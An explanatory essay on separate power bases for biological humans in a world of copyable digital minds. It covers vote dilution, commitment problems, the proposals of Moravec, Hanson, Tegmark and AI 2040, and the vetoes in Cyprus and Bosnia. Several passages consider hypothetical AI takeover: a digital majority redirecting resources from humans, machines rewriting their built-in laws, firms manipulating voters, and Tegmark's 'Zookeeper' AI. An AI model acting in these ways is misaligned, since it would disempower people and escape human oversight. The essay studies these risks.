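# Separate Chambers, Federal Units and Territory for Biological Humans Among Digital Minds

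## Why might biological humans need a power base of their own?

A digital mind runs on computer hardware and can be copied. It may be an AI or an emulation, which is a working software model of a human brain. Digital minds could quickly come to outnumber biological humans ("humans" for short), because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. If they did, and had the same political rights as humans, humans would lose every vote on which the two groups divided, including votes on protections for humans.

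One option is to give humans a separate power base, meaning an institution or territory that they alone control and that has authority over some decisions, its own revenue or its own force. It could be a chamber of the legislature, a unit of a federation or a self-governing territory. The alternative is to rely on parliaments, courts, markets and property law that humans and digital minds would share.

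### The law in December 2026

No AI system votes in any country. US law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, meaning entities with their own rights and duties, and four states have written this exclusion into statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its provision, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not affect corporations the state already recognised. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Tennessee's governor signed Senate Bill 837 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

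More such laws may come. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It did not become law, but its sponsor hopes to bring back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September.

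These are ordinary statutes, which a later legislature can repeal by a simple majority. The Regulatory Review is right that none of them has an expiry date, but it overstates their effect when it complains that they close the question "permanently". According to AI Frontiers, their main effect for now is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. Delaware, by contrast, is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent, which would give the agent something close to a corporation's rights, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster*. They oppose this and argue that almost any rights for AI start a slide towards human disempowerment.

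Digital voters are a future possibility. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, using a narrower definition of digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such systems will exist by 2050 at 50%. Respondents expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited in the first decade after that. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously, so these figures may be too high.

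### Copying and the ballot

The argument for giving digital minds a vote resembles the argument for giving one to anyone else. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with the cognitive makeup of an ordinary adult, who must live under laws and economic rules but has no say in them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI feels anything. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a full member of society is a being with a sense of justice and a conception of its own good. They argue that future AI systems could have both, though today's do not.

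Giving digital minds the vote would differ from earlier extensions of the franchise because digital minds can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with the hardware can reproduce software exactly and quickly, so digital minds could achieve in a fraction of a human lifetime population growth that would take humans centuries. A copy of an adult mind is also an adult from the start, so it has no childhood in which it might come to disagree with its original, and no obvious reason to wait eighteen years to vote.

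"One person, one vote" gives control to whoever can copy digital minds fastest. That may not be the digital minds themselves, since AI Frontiers notes that a single company could create very large numbers of digital voters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once somebody can mass-produce loyal supporters for any cause, a society has to change the rule of one vote per person or regulate the making of such minds. The law professor Ryan Calo posed the same choice in Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *robot rights rule* (2015), where he asked which right we would take away from a sentient machine that claimed both the right to copy itself and the right to take part in democracy.

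Biological humans might not need a power base of their own if the rules for counting votes can change. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, a forum thread on democracy among emulated people, pointed out that total voting power would then stay constant, and the political balance would shift only when somebody changed their mind. Another commenter proposed that new copies get a vote only after they have diverged from the original. A third replied that the copies' makers could design them not to diverge.

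Vote-sharing would stop ballot-stuffing, but it treats the copies badly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), describes a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. If every copy gets a full vote, the mind can gain votes by splitting just before an election. If the copies share one vote, those that want to go on living separately are permanently underrepresented unless they merge back, which for them might resemble dying. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains. Vote-sharing also helps little when a firm trains new minds from scratch, because its owners have only a handful of votes to divide among millions of employees.

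### An electorate that doubles

Suppose that 8 billion humans share an electorate with 1 billion digital voters. The digital voters double every year and the number of humans stays the same. (Everyone votes, children included, to keep the sum simple.)

| Year | Digital voters (billions) | Digital share | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% | 89% |
| 3 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 67% | 33% |
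| 5 | 32 | 80% | 20% |
| 7 | 128 | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

Humans lose their majority after three years. Many constitutions entrench their most important rules, making them harder to change than ordinary law, often by requiring a supermajority of two-thirds or three-quarters. If legislative seats follow the number of voters, digital minds reach two-thirds of the seats in year 4 and three-quarters about seven months later.

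Digital minds reach a share *s* of the electorate after 3 + log₂(*s* / (1 − *s*)) years, where the 3 is the number of doublings needed to grow from 1 billion to 8 billion. They would reach a threshold of 99%, at which almost no constitution could ever be changed, in 9.6 years. A higher threshold therefore only delays the loss of control, and the delay is short because the threshold is raised only once while the population keeps doubling.

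Changing the initial number of digital voters changes the dates but not the pattern. If there are 1 million at the start instead of 1 billion, everything happens ten years later. If there are 1 billion but they double every month, they pass 99% of voters within ten months and go from two-thirds to three-quarters in about eighteen days.

A survey by Caviola and Saad provides a rough check on the assumption of a yearly doubling. It asked how long after the first digital mind the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds, their total capacity to be benefited or harmed, would match that of various numbers of humans. The median answers were 2 years for a million humans, 5 for a billion and 10 for a trillion. Each thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so these answers imply a doubling every four to six months. But welfare capacity doesn't measure the number of digital minds, let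 alone the number of voters, and the question assumed that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Some respondents also expected far slower growth. The mean answer for a billion humans was 89 years, even without those who answered "never". They said that shortages of chips, energy and capital could slow growth, as could government limits on production.

A legal limit on copying is the most direct of these remedies. It has to be adopted early and kept in place, because once digital minds have enough votes to lift it, it will last only as long as they support it.

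The calculation also assumes that digital minds vote as a bloc, which they may not. Shulman and Bostrom observe that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If the digital vote were divided, humans could form alliances and might do well as a swing vote for some years. By year 10, however, even a unanimous human vote would decide a question only if the digital vote split to within 0.8 percentage points. Minds copied from a few originals, or built to support a cause, are also the least likely to split.

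### A bargain that must hold afterwards

Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans and digital minds would have a great deal to quarrel over, since a digital supermajority would control both welfare payments and the system of property rights. If every digital mind could claim a universal basic income, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If officials rationed the money by need, most of it would still go to digital minds, because the same amount would sustain many more of them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy which sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A majority could redirect the energy on those grounds without any hostility towards humans, and might think it was doing the right thing.

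A good compromise is nevertheless easy to describe. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into well-being, or 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the most total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For an ordinary human, it may be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because an economy of digital minds could be so much richer than today's that 0.01% of it would still be vast. While the winner is unknown, both sides have reason to prefer the split to gambling on getting everything.

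The hard part is finding an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other" later on, when humans are outnumbered and outpaced. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to trust when the stronger party will later have both the power and a motive to break it. In the example above, humans hold 89% of the votes on the day of the bargain and under 1% ten years later. Everyone may be sincere on the day, but Shulman and Bostrom also expect economic pressure to replace older digital minds with newer editions very often, so the minds that have to keep the promise may not be the ones that made it.

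Digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, which makes this problem worse. Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars, revolutions and expropriations could come at their usual intervals, but measured in the time digital minds experience. If a political order broke down once every hundred years of its citizens' experience, then at a thousandfold speed it would break down about every five weeks by the calendar. They add that once one side is overwhelmingly dominant, coercion may take little effort and so become more attractive.

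Shulman and Bostrom's own remedies depend on how the digital side is designed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and to design their successors likewise, then ask whether it is objectionable to engineer consent in this way. Bostrom and Shulman add "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Humans would be the weaker party to such an agreement, and a treaty bot would protect them only as well as they could inspect it for hidden flaws.

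A separate power base would let the constitution require the consent of humans, counted on their own, and this protection would not erode as a supermajority rule does when the electorate grows, because even a trillion new digital voters would add nothing to the human count. This is the strongest argument for separation, but it concerns formal power, which is what the law entitles a group to do, rather than effective power, which is what the group can in fact do or prevent. A human veto would have the same legal force in year 10 as in year 0, but by then digital minds might run the courts, the power stations and the army, and humans might have lost the influence that came from others needing their work. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a related point about justice in general. Rawls thought that people have reason to accept fair terms because they are roughly equal in power and nobody can dominate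 the rest, but this rough equality may not hold for minds that can multiply at will.

Counting humans separately could be unfair to digital minds. If the two groups had an equal say, after ten years each human in the example would carry as much weight in a joint decision as 128 digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. Their test is whether we would accept the same rule among humans in a similar position. They argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden debris, societies would surely restrict reproduction, and that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most clones. That reasoning supports limits on the votes of copies more than it supports a permanent veto for humans as such. Shulman and Bostrom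 cautiously defend an arrangement that preserves human property rights and social privilege, as a practical compromise under moral uncertainty. They compare it to the protection of minorities that are expensive to support, such as white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

### Three forms and four powers

A separate power base could take three forms. A human chamber would be one house of a shared legislature, elected only by humans, that could block or delay laws. A human federal unit would be a state or province in a larger federation, with its own government and authority over matters that the constitution assigns to it. A human territory would be land that humans govern themselves, with its own resources, inside or outside a larger state.

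Upper houses differ enormously in strength, as do autonomous regions, so the name of an arrangement is a poor guide to how much power it gives humans. It helps to ask whether a proposal gives them four things: decisions they can make or block, revenue that others cannot cut off, a force such as the police or an army, and a say in whether the arrangement is abolished.

| | Chamber | Federal unit | Territory |
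|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Blocks or delays common laws, rarely makes its own | Makes its own laws on listed matters | Makes most of its own laws |
| Revenue | None of its own | Some taxes, often with transfers from the centre | Its own land and resources, if they earn enough |
| Force | None | Usually police, rarely an army | Possibly both |
| Say over its own abolition | Only if abolition needs its consent | Only if amendments need its consent | Depends on the founding law or treaty, and on force |

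These entries describe what each form usually allows, and a founding document could grant more or less. A chamber that controls neither money nor police depends on others to obey its veto. A territory that controls both can still fail if the larger state may rewrite its charter by ordinary law, because a majority could then take its powers away.

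## Who has proposed separate institutions or territory for humans?

Since at least 1993, writers on AI have described futures divided between humans and machines, usually with humans getting the Earth. Most were predicting or imagining this division, and only a few recommended it. They tend to be clearer about who would live where than about who would enforce the division.

### An Earth for retired humans

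Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that by about 2050 robots would do almost all the work and humanity would retire. Fully automated companies would own property and make contracts, as corporations do today. Governments would tax these companies and pay the money to humans as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age until it approached birth.

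In Moravec's account, only humans would vote. He saw no precedent or motive for extending the vote to robots, and thought it would be one of the very few advantages humans had left. Their main job as voters would be to protect their pensions. He expected few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role. This avoids the problem of an electorate that keeps doubling, but only by assuming that the machines never join it, and it does not answer the case for giving digital minds a vote.

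Humans would not own the whole planet, because the companies would keep their sites. Moravec expected the companies to prefer places that humans find too hot, dry or remote. The companies would later move much of their research into space, because human voters would put high taxes on large and dangerous plants on Earth.

Humans would not do much of the enforcing either. Governments could fine or dissolve a company that broke the rules, if necessary with force bought from other companies, but Moravec put more trust in controls inside the software. Each company's basic motives would include something like the whole of corporate law, including human rights and anti-trust provisions, so it would not want to cheat. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing to serve it or by using force. Anti-trust rules would make overgrown companies split up,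 so a few of them could not collude as easily.

So far this is mostly prediction, but Moravec does recommend a rule, as "a good compromise", for people who want to become more than human. Everyone could improve their body and mind within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further, for instance by converting themselves into a robot, would have to give up their legal standing as a human, including the vote, their pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec feared that an outright ban would drive such conversions underground, and that with no limits at all, transformed humans might trample the planet.

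The exit rule matters for voting as well as for safety. An emulation of a living citizen has perhaps the best claim of any digital mind to a vote, because it remembers being a voter. Under Moravec's rule it would lose that claim by becoming an emulation, so the electorate would stay biological. (He does allow that voters might let an emigrant leave behind one copy, modified to prefer staying.)

Moravec acknowledges several weaknesses. He expected people to live in small self-governing "tribes", and a tribe that taxed companies too heavily would drive them away and lose its income. Companies competing for customers would also build detailed models of human psychology and steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voters who can be steered this way keep their formal power but lose their effective power to whoever steers them.

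Space is a bigger worry. Some company divisions would lose their parent firms and, with no human voters to direct them, gradually rewrite their inbuilt laws. The ex-humans would never have had such laws. Moravec thought that both groups would develop faster than Earth's tame economy, and he suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence. Humans would then depend on Earth's machines for protection from machines that were developing faster.

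His later book *Robot* sounds less confident that humans would be in charge. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), his book describes companies that people own "only nominally" and suggests that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve or like pets.

### Land that the machines leave alone

The economist Robin Hanson predicted that humans and emulations ("ems") would occupy separate parts of the Earth without any law requiring it. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about his book *The Age of Em*, he said that ems would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the planet to humans, "at least for a while". Humans would all have to retire quickly, but as a group they would be rich and getting richer. Hanson advised people to secure assets or insurance beforehand, which suggests that he didn't assume anyone else would support them.

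"A while" could be short. Hanson thought the age of ems might last only a year or two before something else happened, and he did not know what. A typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, so ems would experience that period as one or two thousand years, and their population would grow very fast during it. In this scenario humans keep the countryside because ems have little use for it, and that could change within months. Hanson stressed that he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it. Elsewhere he has put more weight on humans and machines sharing the same property law.

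One scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* also relies on property law. The scenario divides the world into human-only, mixed and machine zones. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a "Libertarian Utopia" in which humans, cyborgs, uploads (emulations) and superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) coexist peacefully thanks to property rights. Landowners depend on others to respect their title. A zone that rests on private ownership alone could shrink through legal sales.

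Tegmark presents the libertarian utopia as one of twelve possible scenarios in the book, and several of the others are grim. In the "Zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around and gives them somewhere to live, but they have no power over what happens to them there and feel like zoo animals.

In *Import AI 427*, Clark (2025) describes a more hopeful essay, *A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence*, which is part forecast and part short story. In the essay, people choose between staying on Earth unaugmented and joining the machines, either by merging with them and leaving the planet or by uploading themselves. A tax on computing power pays for a vast welfare system, and powerful machines watch over both groups.

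This is close to Moravec's arrangement and has a similar gap. The essay does not assume that AI is conscious, but Clark increasingly thinks that self-awareness comes with intelligence. If he is right, the machines that guard and support everybody might have claims of their own, and we would need to ask whether they agreed to do this work.

### A promise made in advance

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post, makes a recommendation, though its main purpose is not to protect an outvoted minority. It assumes that if AI safety succeeds, humans will probably decide what happens to the universe. It argues that the best future might contain few or no biological humans. For example, if digital people can live equally good lives on far fewer resources, a universe full of them could be thousands or millions of times better. But living humans can hardly consider this fairly when the conclusion might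 be that something should replace them.

The proposed solution is to remove the threat to humans before deciding anything else, by committing to reserve the Earth or the solar system for them forever. This would set aside very little, because the reachable universe could contain a septillion (10^24) star systems and the sanctuary would take up at most one. By the same count, the 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would be a hundred quintillion star systems.

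The promise is quite persuasive as a way of reducing bias, provided that people believe it. The post does not explain who would govern the sanctuary, pay for it or defend it. Humans can make the promise without anybody's consent while they are still in control, but they would most need it to be kept after they had used their clearer judgement to fill the rest of the universe with something else. This is the commitment problem again, and here the commitment would have to last forever.

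The post also shifts between promising sanctuary to all humans now alive and promising a place for humans in general. The first promise could lapse when the last of those people died. The second would have to last for generations and would need rules for how many people the reserve could hold and who counted as human.

A commenter distinguishes between humanity getting to live and humanity keeping control of the future. An AI that cared about humans only a little might let them live but keep control for itself. The result could look just like the sanctuary in the post, but humans would live there with the AI's permission.

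### One constitution or two peoples

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar focus on constitutions, whereas the writers discussed so far focus on where humans would live. They reject simply extending existing human rights and duties to artificial persons, whose needs and vulnerabilities would be so different. They ask whether the two groups should share one constitution or deal with each other as separate peoples. Their model for the second option is Rawls's "law of peoples", his account of the principles that decent societies would accept in their relations with one another. Each group might have its own principles of justice, with mutual recognition and some constitutional links between them.

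Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say they cannot begin to answer these questions, so this is neither a recommendation nor a forecast. It assigns no land, revenue or force. But two of their worries are relevant to the choice.

The first is about writing fair terms. Rawls asked people to choose principles as if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Humans may be unable to imagine the position of an artificial person, which might have no inner life at all, although an artificial person trained on an enormous body of human writing could be much better at imagining ours. The difficulty for humans counts in favour of separate constitutions, since each group could write the one it would live under.

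The other worry is that artificial persons might not need to cooperate with humans. They could live on computing power and energy instead of food and shelter, and they might gain little from human help. Separate constitutions don't solve this, because a treaty between two peoples also depends on both having a reason to keep it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether a human could opt in to the constitution of artificial persons, and whether an artificial person could opt in to the human one. Under Moravec's exit rule, switching groups requires a large sacrifice and is apparently permanent. An opt-in rule would let people choose their group, which seems fairer to an emulated human who still feels human. But the human side would need some power to refuse applicants, or digital minds could soon outnumber humans there too.

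### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published a much more detailed plan, *AI 2040*. The group calls this scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centres. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause development at AI systems roughly as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably have the goals people intend it to have.

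Under Plan A, if that work succeeds, people would hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to aligned AI systems around 2040 and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that a president would still make the day-to-day decisions. But if somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

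In *Plan A*, humans run the government and AI systems can block them on the gravest matters. This is nearly the opposite of a human chamber, which could let humans block the actions of a government run by digital minds. Humans keep control of ordinary policy in *Plan A* because the AI systems, being aligned, let them. That may be a better guarantee than any constitution if the alignment is real, but if it is faulty, humans have already given up the weapons they might have used to resist.

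The plan's treatment of land is also the reverse of a human reserve, because it confines the machines. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a rule that restricts AI-enabled industry to closely monitored special economic zones and caps the growth of robots and computing power at fourfold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the zones are meant to prevent an arms race and stop anyone from secretly making something like a bioweapon, with the added benefit of keeping giant factories out of people's neighbourhoods. Even at the capped rate, the number of robots could grow about a thousandfold in five years, which would create strong pressure to enlarge the zones. The reviewer expects the cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and is unsure what to think of the geographical limits.

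Humans would live on a "citizen's dividend" tied to the production of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would start at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for falling prices, but *Plan A by AI 2040* mentions $45,000 as early as 2032. Only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Most people would then depend on the dividend or on what they already owned.

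The group covered the rest of the universe in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance, and kept it out of the main text because it worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a critique of the epilogue, describes a system in which people receive claims on resources in space and can trade them for assets on Earth. The supplement considers imposing a waiting period before anyone may sell, and releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. One plan gives 10% to people who behaved altruistically. A set of Universal Rights would limit what people could do to one another. The critique favours shares that nobody can sell, predicting that the rich would buy up any others.

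Individuals own these claims and can sell them, so a human majority in some region of space could disappear without anyone breaking a rule. The scheme could make humans very rich, but it does not give them a territory that they hold as a group.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the supplement's suggestion that every probe sent to another star might carry a "nightwatchman ASI", an artificial superintelligence that would stop the new colony from seizing others' resources. The guard has to travel with the colonists because of the distances. If one galaxy conquered another, the neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and by then punishment would be pointless.

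Forethought, a research organisation, develops the idea further. Its nightwatchman would always be stronger than the colony, would monitor the colony's industry and any new superintelligences, and would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Voters could update its rules. Forethought admits that a bad set of rules might become permanent, that identical nightwatchmen would share any bug, and that the surveillance would have to be fairly extensive. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow code.

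Moravec's police clauses and the nightwatchman are the most developed proposals for enforcement. In both, humans write the rules and a machine enforces them, so humans cannot make anyone obey the rules unless the machine works as designed.

### The human chamber

None of these proposals includes a human chamber. Moravec reserves the entire electorate for humans, so he does not need one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave room for one when they mention constitutional links between two peoples, but they do not design it. The idea of a human chamber is mostly an extrapolation from existing upper houses, and the best evidence about how it would work is what those houses have managed to block.

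## What can a chamber with a veto protect, and how is it overcome?

A human chamber would share lawmaking with another chamber that digital minds elected or dominated, and a bill would need the consent of both. The human chamber could block a bill permanently if its veto were absolute, but could only delay one if its veto were suspensory. Cyprus, Bosnia, South Africa and Britain have all given a minority or a privileged class a veto of some kind over the laws of a shared state. Only Bosnia's is still in force in anything like its original form.

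### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun, a US senator and former vice-president who died in 1850, made the classic argument for such a veto in *A Disquisition on Government*. He reasoned that people feel what happens to themselves more strongly than what happens to others, so anyone who holds power will tend to abuse it. Elections make rulers answer to the majority, but the majority then holds the power and has the same tendency to abuse it.

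Calhoun's solution was to require a "concurrent majority" rather than a "numerical majority" counted across the whole community. The government could act only if every major interest agreed, each through its own majority. Each interest would then have what he called a negative power, the power to stop the others.

He also argued that a written list of rights would not be enough, because the majority controls the government and will read the limits on its power loosely, while the minority will read them strictly. The majority wins that dispute because it has the votes and the physical force. Dividing power among a legislature, an executive and courts doesn't help if the same majority comes to control all three. This is a serious objection to protecting humans with rights alone, but it also applies to a human chamber's veto, which would be a written rule too.

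Calhoun thought that a government could need everyone's consent without being paralysed. He compared it to a jury, whose members nearly always reach a unanimous verdict because they have to. Interests that must agree or face anarchy would likewise compromise. A modern defence, *Calhoun's concurrent majority as a generality norm*, adds that the veto would push lawmakers towards rules that treat everybody alike, because a minority would block any law that singled it out.

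The jury comparison assumes that deadlock is bad for everyone, as it is for jurors, who all want to go home. But one side can wait if it is content with how things are or where they are heading.

Calhoun's theory also had a notorious flaw, because he would not have given slaves a veto. He denied that all people are equally entitled to liberty. The Online Library of Liberty (2021) names the concurrent majority and his defence of racial slavery as his two main contributions to American political thought. Someone has to decide which groups get a veto before bargaining can start, and digital minds could fairly object if humans made that decision alone.

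### Two chambers on a line

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The winset is the set of policies that all the veto players prefer to the current one. If it is empty, nothing can pass. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, and the winset tends to be smaller when the players want very different things.

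Suppose a common fund can buy 10 units of goods. A policy's position, from 0 to 10, is the number of units that go to digital minds, and humans get the rest. The human chamber's ideal policy is 2, the digital chamber's is 9, and the current law is 5. Each chamber votes for any policy closer to its ideal than the current law is.

If the law starts at 5, the human chamber will accept only policies below 5 and the digital chamber only policies above 5, so neither can change the law. The same is true of any starting point from 2 to 9, even if the digital electorate grows.

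Suppose the law sets the human payment as a sum of money, and prices then rise to two and a half times their old level, which takes just under ten years at 10% inflation. The payment used to buy 5 units and now buys 2, so the effective policy has moved from 5 to 8. The humans want to restore the old value, but the digital chamber refuses because the current outcome is only one step from its ideal and the old one is four steps away.

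| Effective policy | Human chamber accepts | Digital chamber accepts | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 5 | Above 5 | Nothing |
| 8 | Below 8 | Above 8 | Nothing |
| 10 | Below 10 | Above 8 and below 10 | Anything between 8 and 10 |

In the last row, inflation continues until the payment is worthless. The digital chamber would like humans to have 1 unit, so it will finally agree to an increase, but it will never agree to restore more than 2 of the original 5. The humans have lost most of their income without losing a vote or having a bill to veto.

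Political scientists call this policy drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define it as a change in a policy's effects because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. They say it is most likely when politics is polarised, when many actors can block a bill and when laws have weak provisions for automatic updating. A human chamber would be another body that could block bills, and probably a very polarised one. Drift is also hard to campaign against, because the side that benefits doesn't have to propose anything.

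Inflation is only one cause. Galvin and Hacker mention regulators that do not gain inspectors as the population grows. If a law paid for a fixed number of inspectors to catch illegal copying, and the digital population doubled every year, each inspector would have about a thousand times as many minds to check after ten years.

A veto protects whoever gains from leaving the law unchanged, so drift can also favour humans. If prices fell, the payment would buy more, and the human chamber could block any cut to it.

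### Keeping protections up to date

The simplest remedy is to link payments to prices from the start, but the choice of prices matters. If computing became much cheaper while food and land became more expensive, a general price index might barely change even as humans' cost of living rose sharply.

Indexing also works only for changes that somebody foresaw. For unforeseen changes, the chambers could let an agency adjust policy. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) models a legislature that needs a supermajority to pass anything. The outcome of a policy is the policy plus a random shock, and each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal. Callander and Krehbiel show that legislators who cannot agree on a new law may still agree to let an agency offset the shocks.

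Suppose that events might push the outcome for the two chambers above from 5 to either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and that the chambers would then be stuck there. The expected loss is 18 for the humans and 25 for the digital minds. If an agency keeps the outcome at 5, the losses are 9 and 16, so both sides gain from creating it. But if everyone already knew that events would push the outcome to 8, the digital chamber would refuse, because its loss would be 1 without the agency and 16 with it. The chambers therefore have to create the agency before they know whom the changes will favour. Callander and Krehbiel also find that legislators who control the agenda usually exploit the prospect of drift to get a better deal, which leaves some of the fluctuation in place.

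The human chamber could also retaliate by blocking a new law that the digital chamber needed on another subject until the digital chamber restored the payment. Turkish Cypriot politicians tried something like this in 1961.

### Separate majorities in Cyprus

Cyprus's 1960 independence constitution gave Turkish Cypriots 15 of the 50 seats in a single House of Representatives and Greek Cypriots the other 35. Their share of the population would have given Turkish Cypriots 10 seats, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*. Most laws needed an ordinary majority, but taxes, changes to the electoral law and laws on municipalities needed a majority of each group's members, so eight Turkish Cypriots could stop a tax that the other 42 members wanted.

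In 1961 Turkish Cypriot representatives used their veto to block an extension of the existing tax law and then an income tax bill, which left the republic without such legislation for four years, according to the Cypriot House of Representatives' *Historical review*. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution* calls the votes a protest at the government's failure to implement the constitution. Turkish Cypriots complained that they had not received the 30% of civil service posts they were due, and the two communities could not agree on separate municipalities or on whether to have a mixed army.

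President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, made a similar diagnosis from the other side. In *Point 5 of November 30 1963 proposal* (2011), a blog post that reproduces part of his case for amending the constitution, he argues that the Turkish Cypriot members abused their veto by blocking tax bills whose contents they did not object to. But they could not use a veto to appoint a civil servant or set up a municipality, and withholding taxes was one of the few ways they had to pressure a government that they thought was breaking its promises.

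The tactic hurt the government without settling the disputes. Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown* reports that it seriously limited revenue. Each community had its own communal chamber, which could raise some taxes, and Makarios complained that the country now had three income tax systems and unprecedented tax evasion. Both sides formed paramilitary forces. The constitutional court had one judge from each community and a neutral president, a German professor, who resigned in July 1963 because of a statement by Makarios.

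In November Makarios proposed several changes, including abolishing the separate majorities, and Turkey rejected them all. Fighting broke out in December, and the UN authorised a peacekeeping force in March 1964, according to Country Studies' *Cyprus 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. The tax veto was only one cause of the collapse. *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown* emphasises that each side believed the other was already violating the constitution and used this to justify its own arbitrary actions. Still, the sequence fits Tsebelis's warning that when a political system cannot produce change, somebody may replace the government or the regime instead.

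### Bosnia's House of Peoples

Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement, gives the state parliament an upper house of 15 delegates: five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. If three of a people's five delegates declare that a proposal would harm that people's "vital interest", the proposal needs a majority of each people's delegates. The constitution does not define a vital interest. If another people's delegates dispute the claim, a joint commission has five days to resolve it before the matter goes to the Constitutional Court.

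Delegates can block business without invoking a vital interest. The house needs at least three delegates from each people for a quorum, so three from the same people can stop its work by staying away. Another rule lets members from either of the country's two regions block decisions in both houses, and politicians have used it much more often than the vital-interest veto.

In Bosnia, an outsider has usually broken the deadlock. In 1997 the governments overseeing the peace allowed their envoy, the High Representative, to impose laws. He soon imposed a citizenship law and a national flag because Bosnian politicians could not agree on them. This keeps the state running, but it weakens the pressure to compromise that Calhoun relied on, since politicians can leave unpopular concessions to the envoy. It also provokes new boycotts. When the High Representative outlawed genocide denial in July 2021,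 Serb representatives withdrew from decision-making in the state's institutions for months.

Bosnia's rules also exclude people who belong to none of the three groups. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for the House of Peoples or the three-member presidency. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour. It accepted that the arrangement had helped to end a brutal war, but found the continuing exclusion discriminatory and said power could be shared in less exclusive ways. It ruled similarly in 2014 for Azra Zornić, who declined to declare an ethnicity, and in 2016 for Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak barred from standing for the presidency because of the region he lived in.

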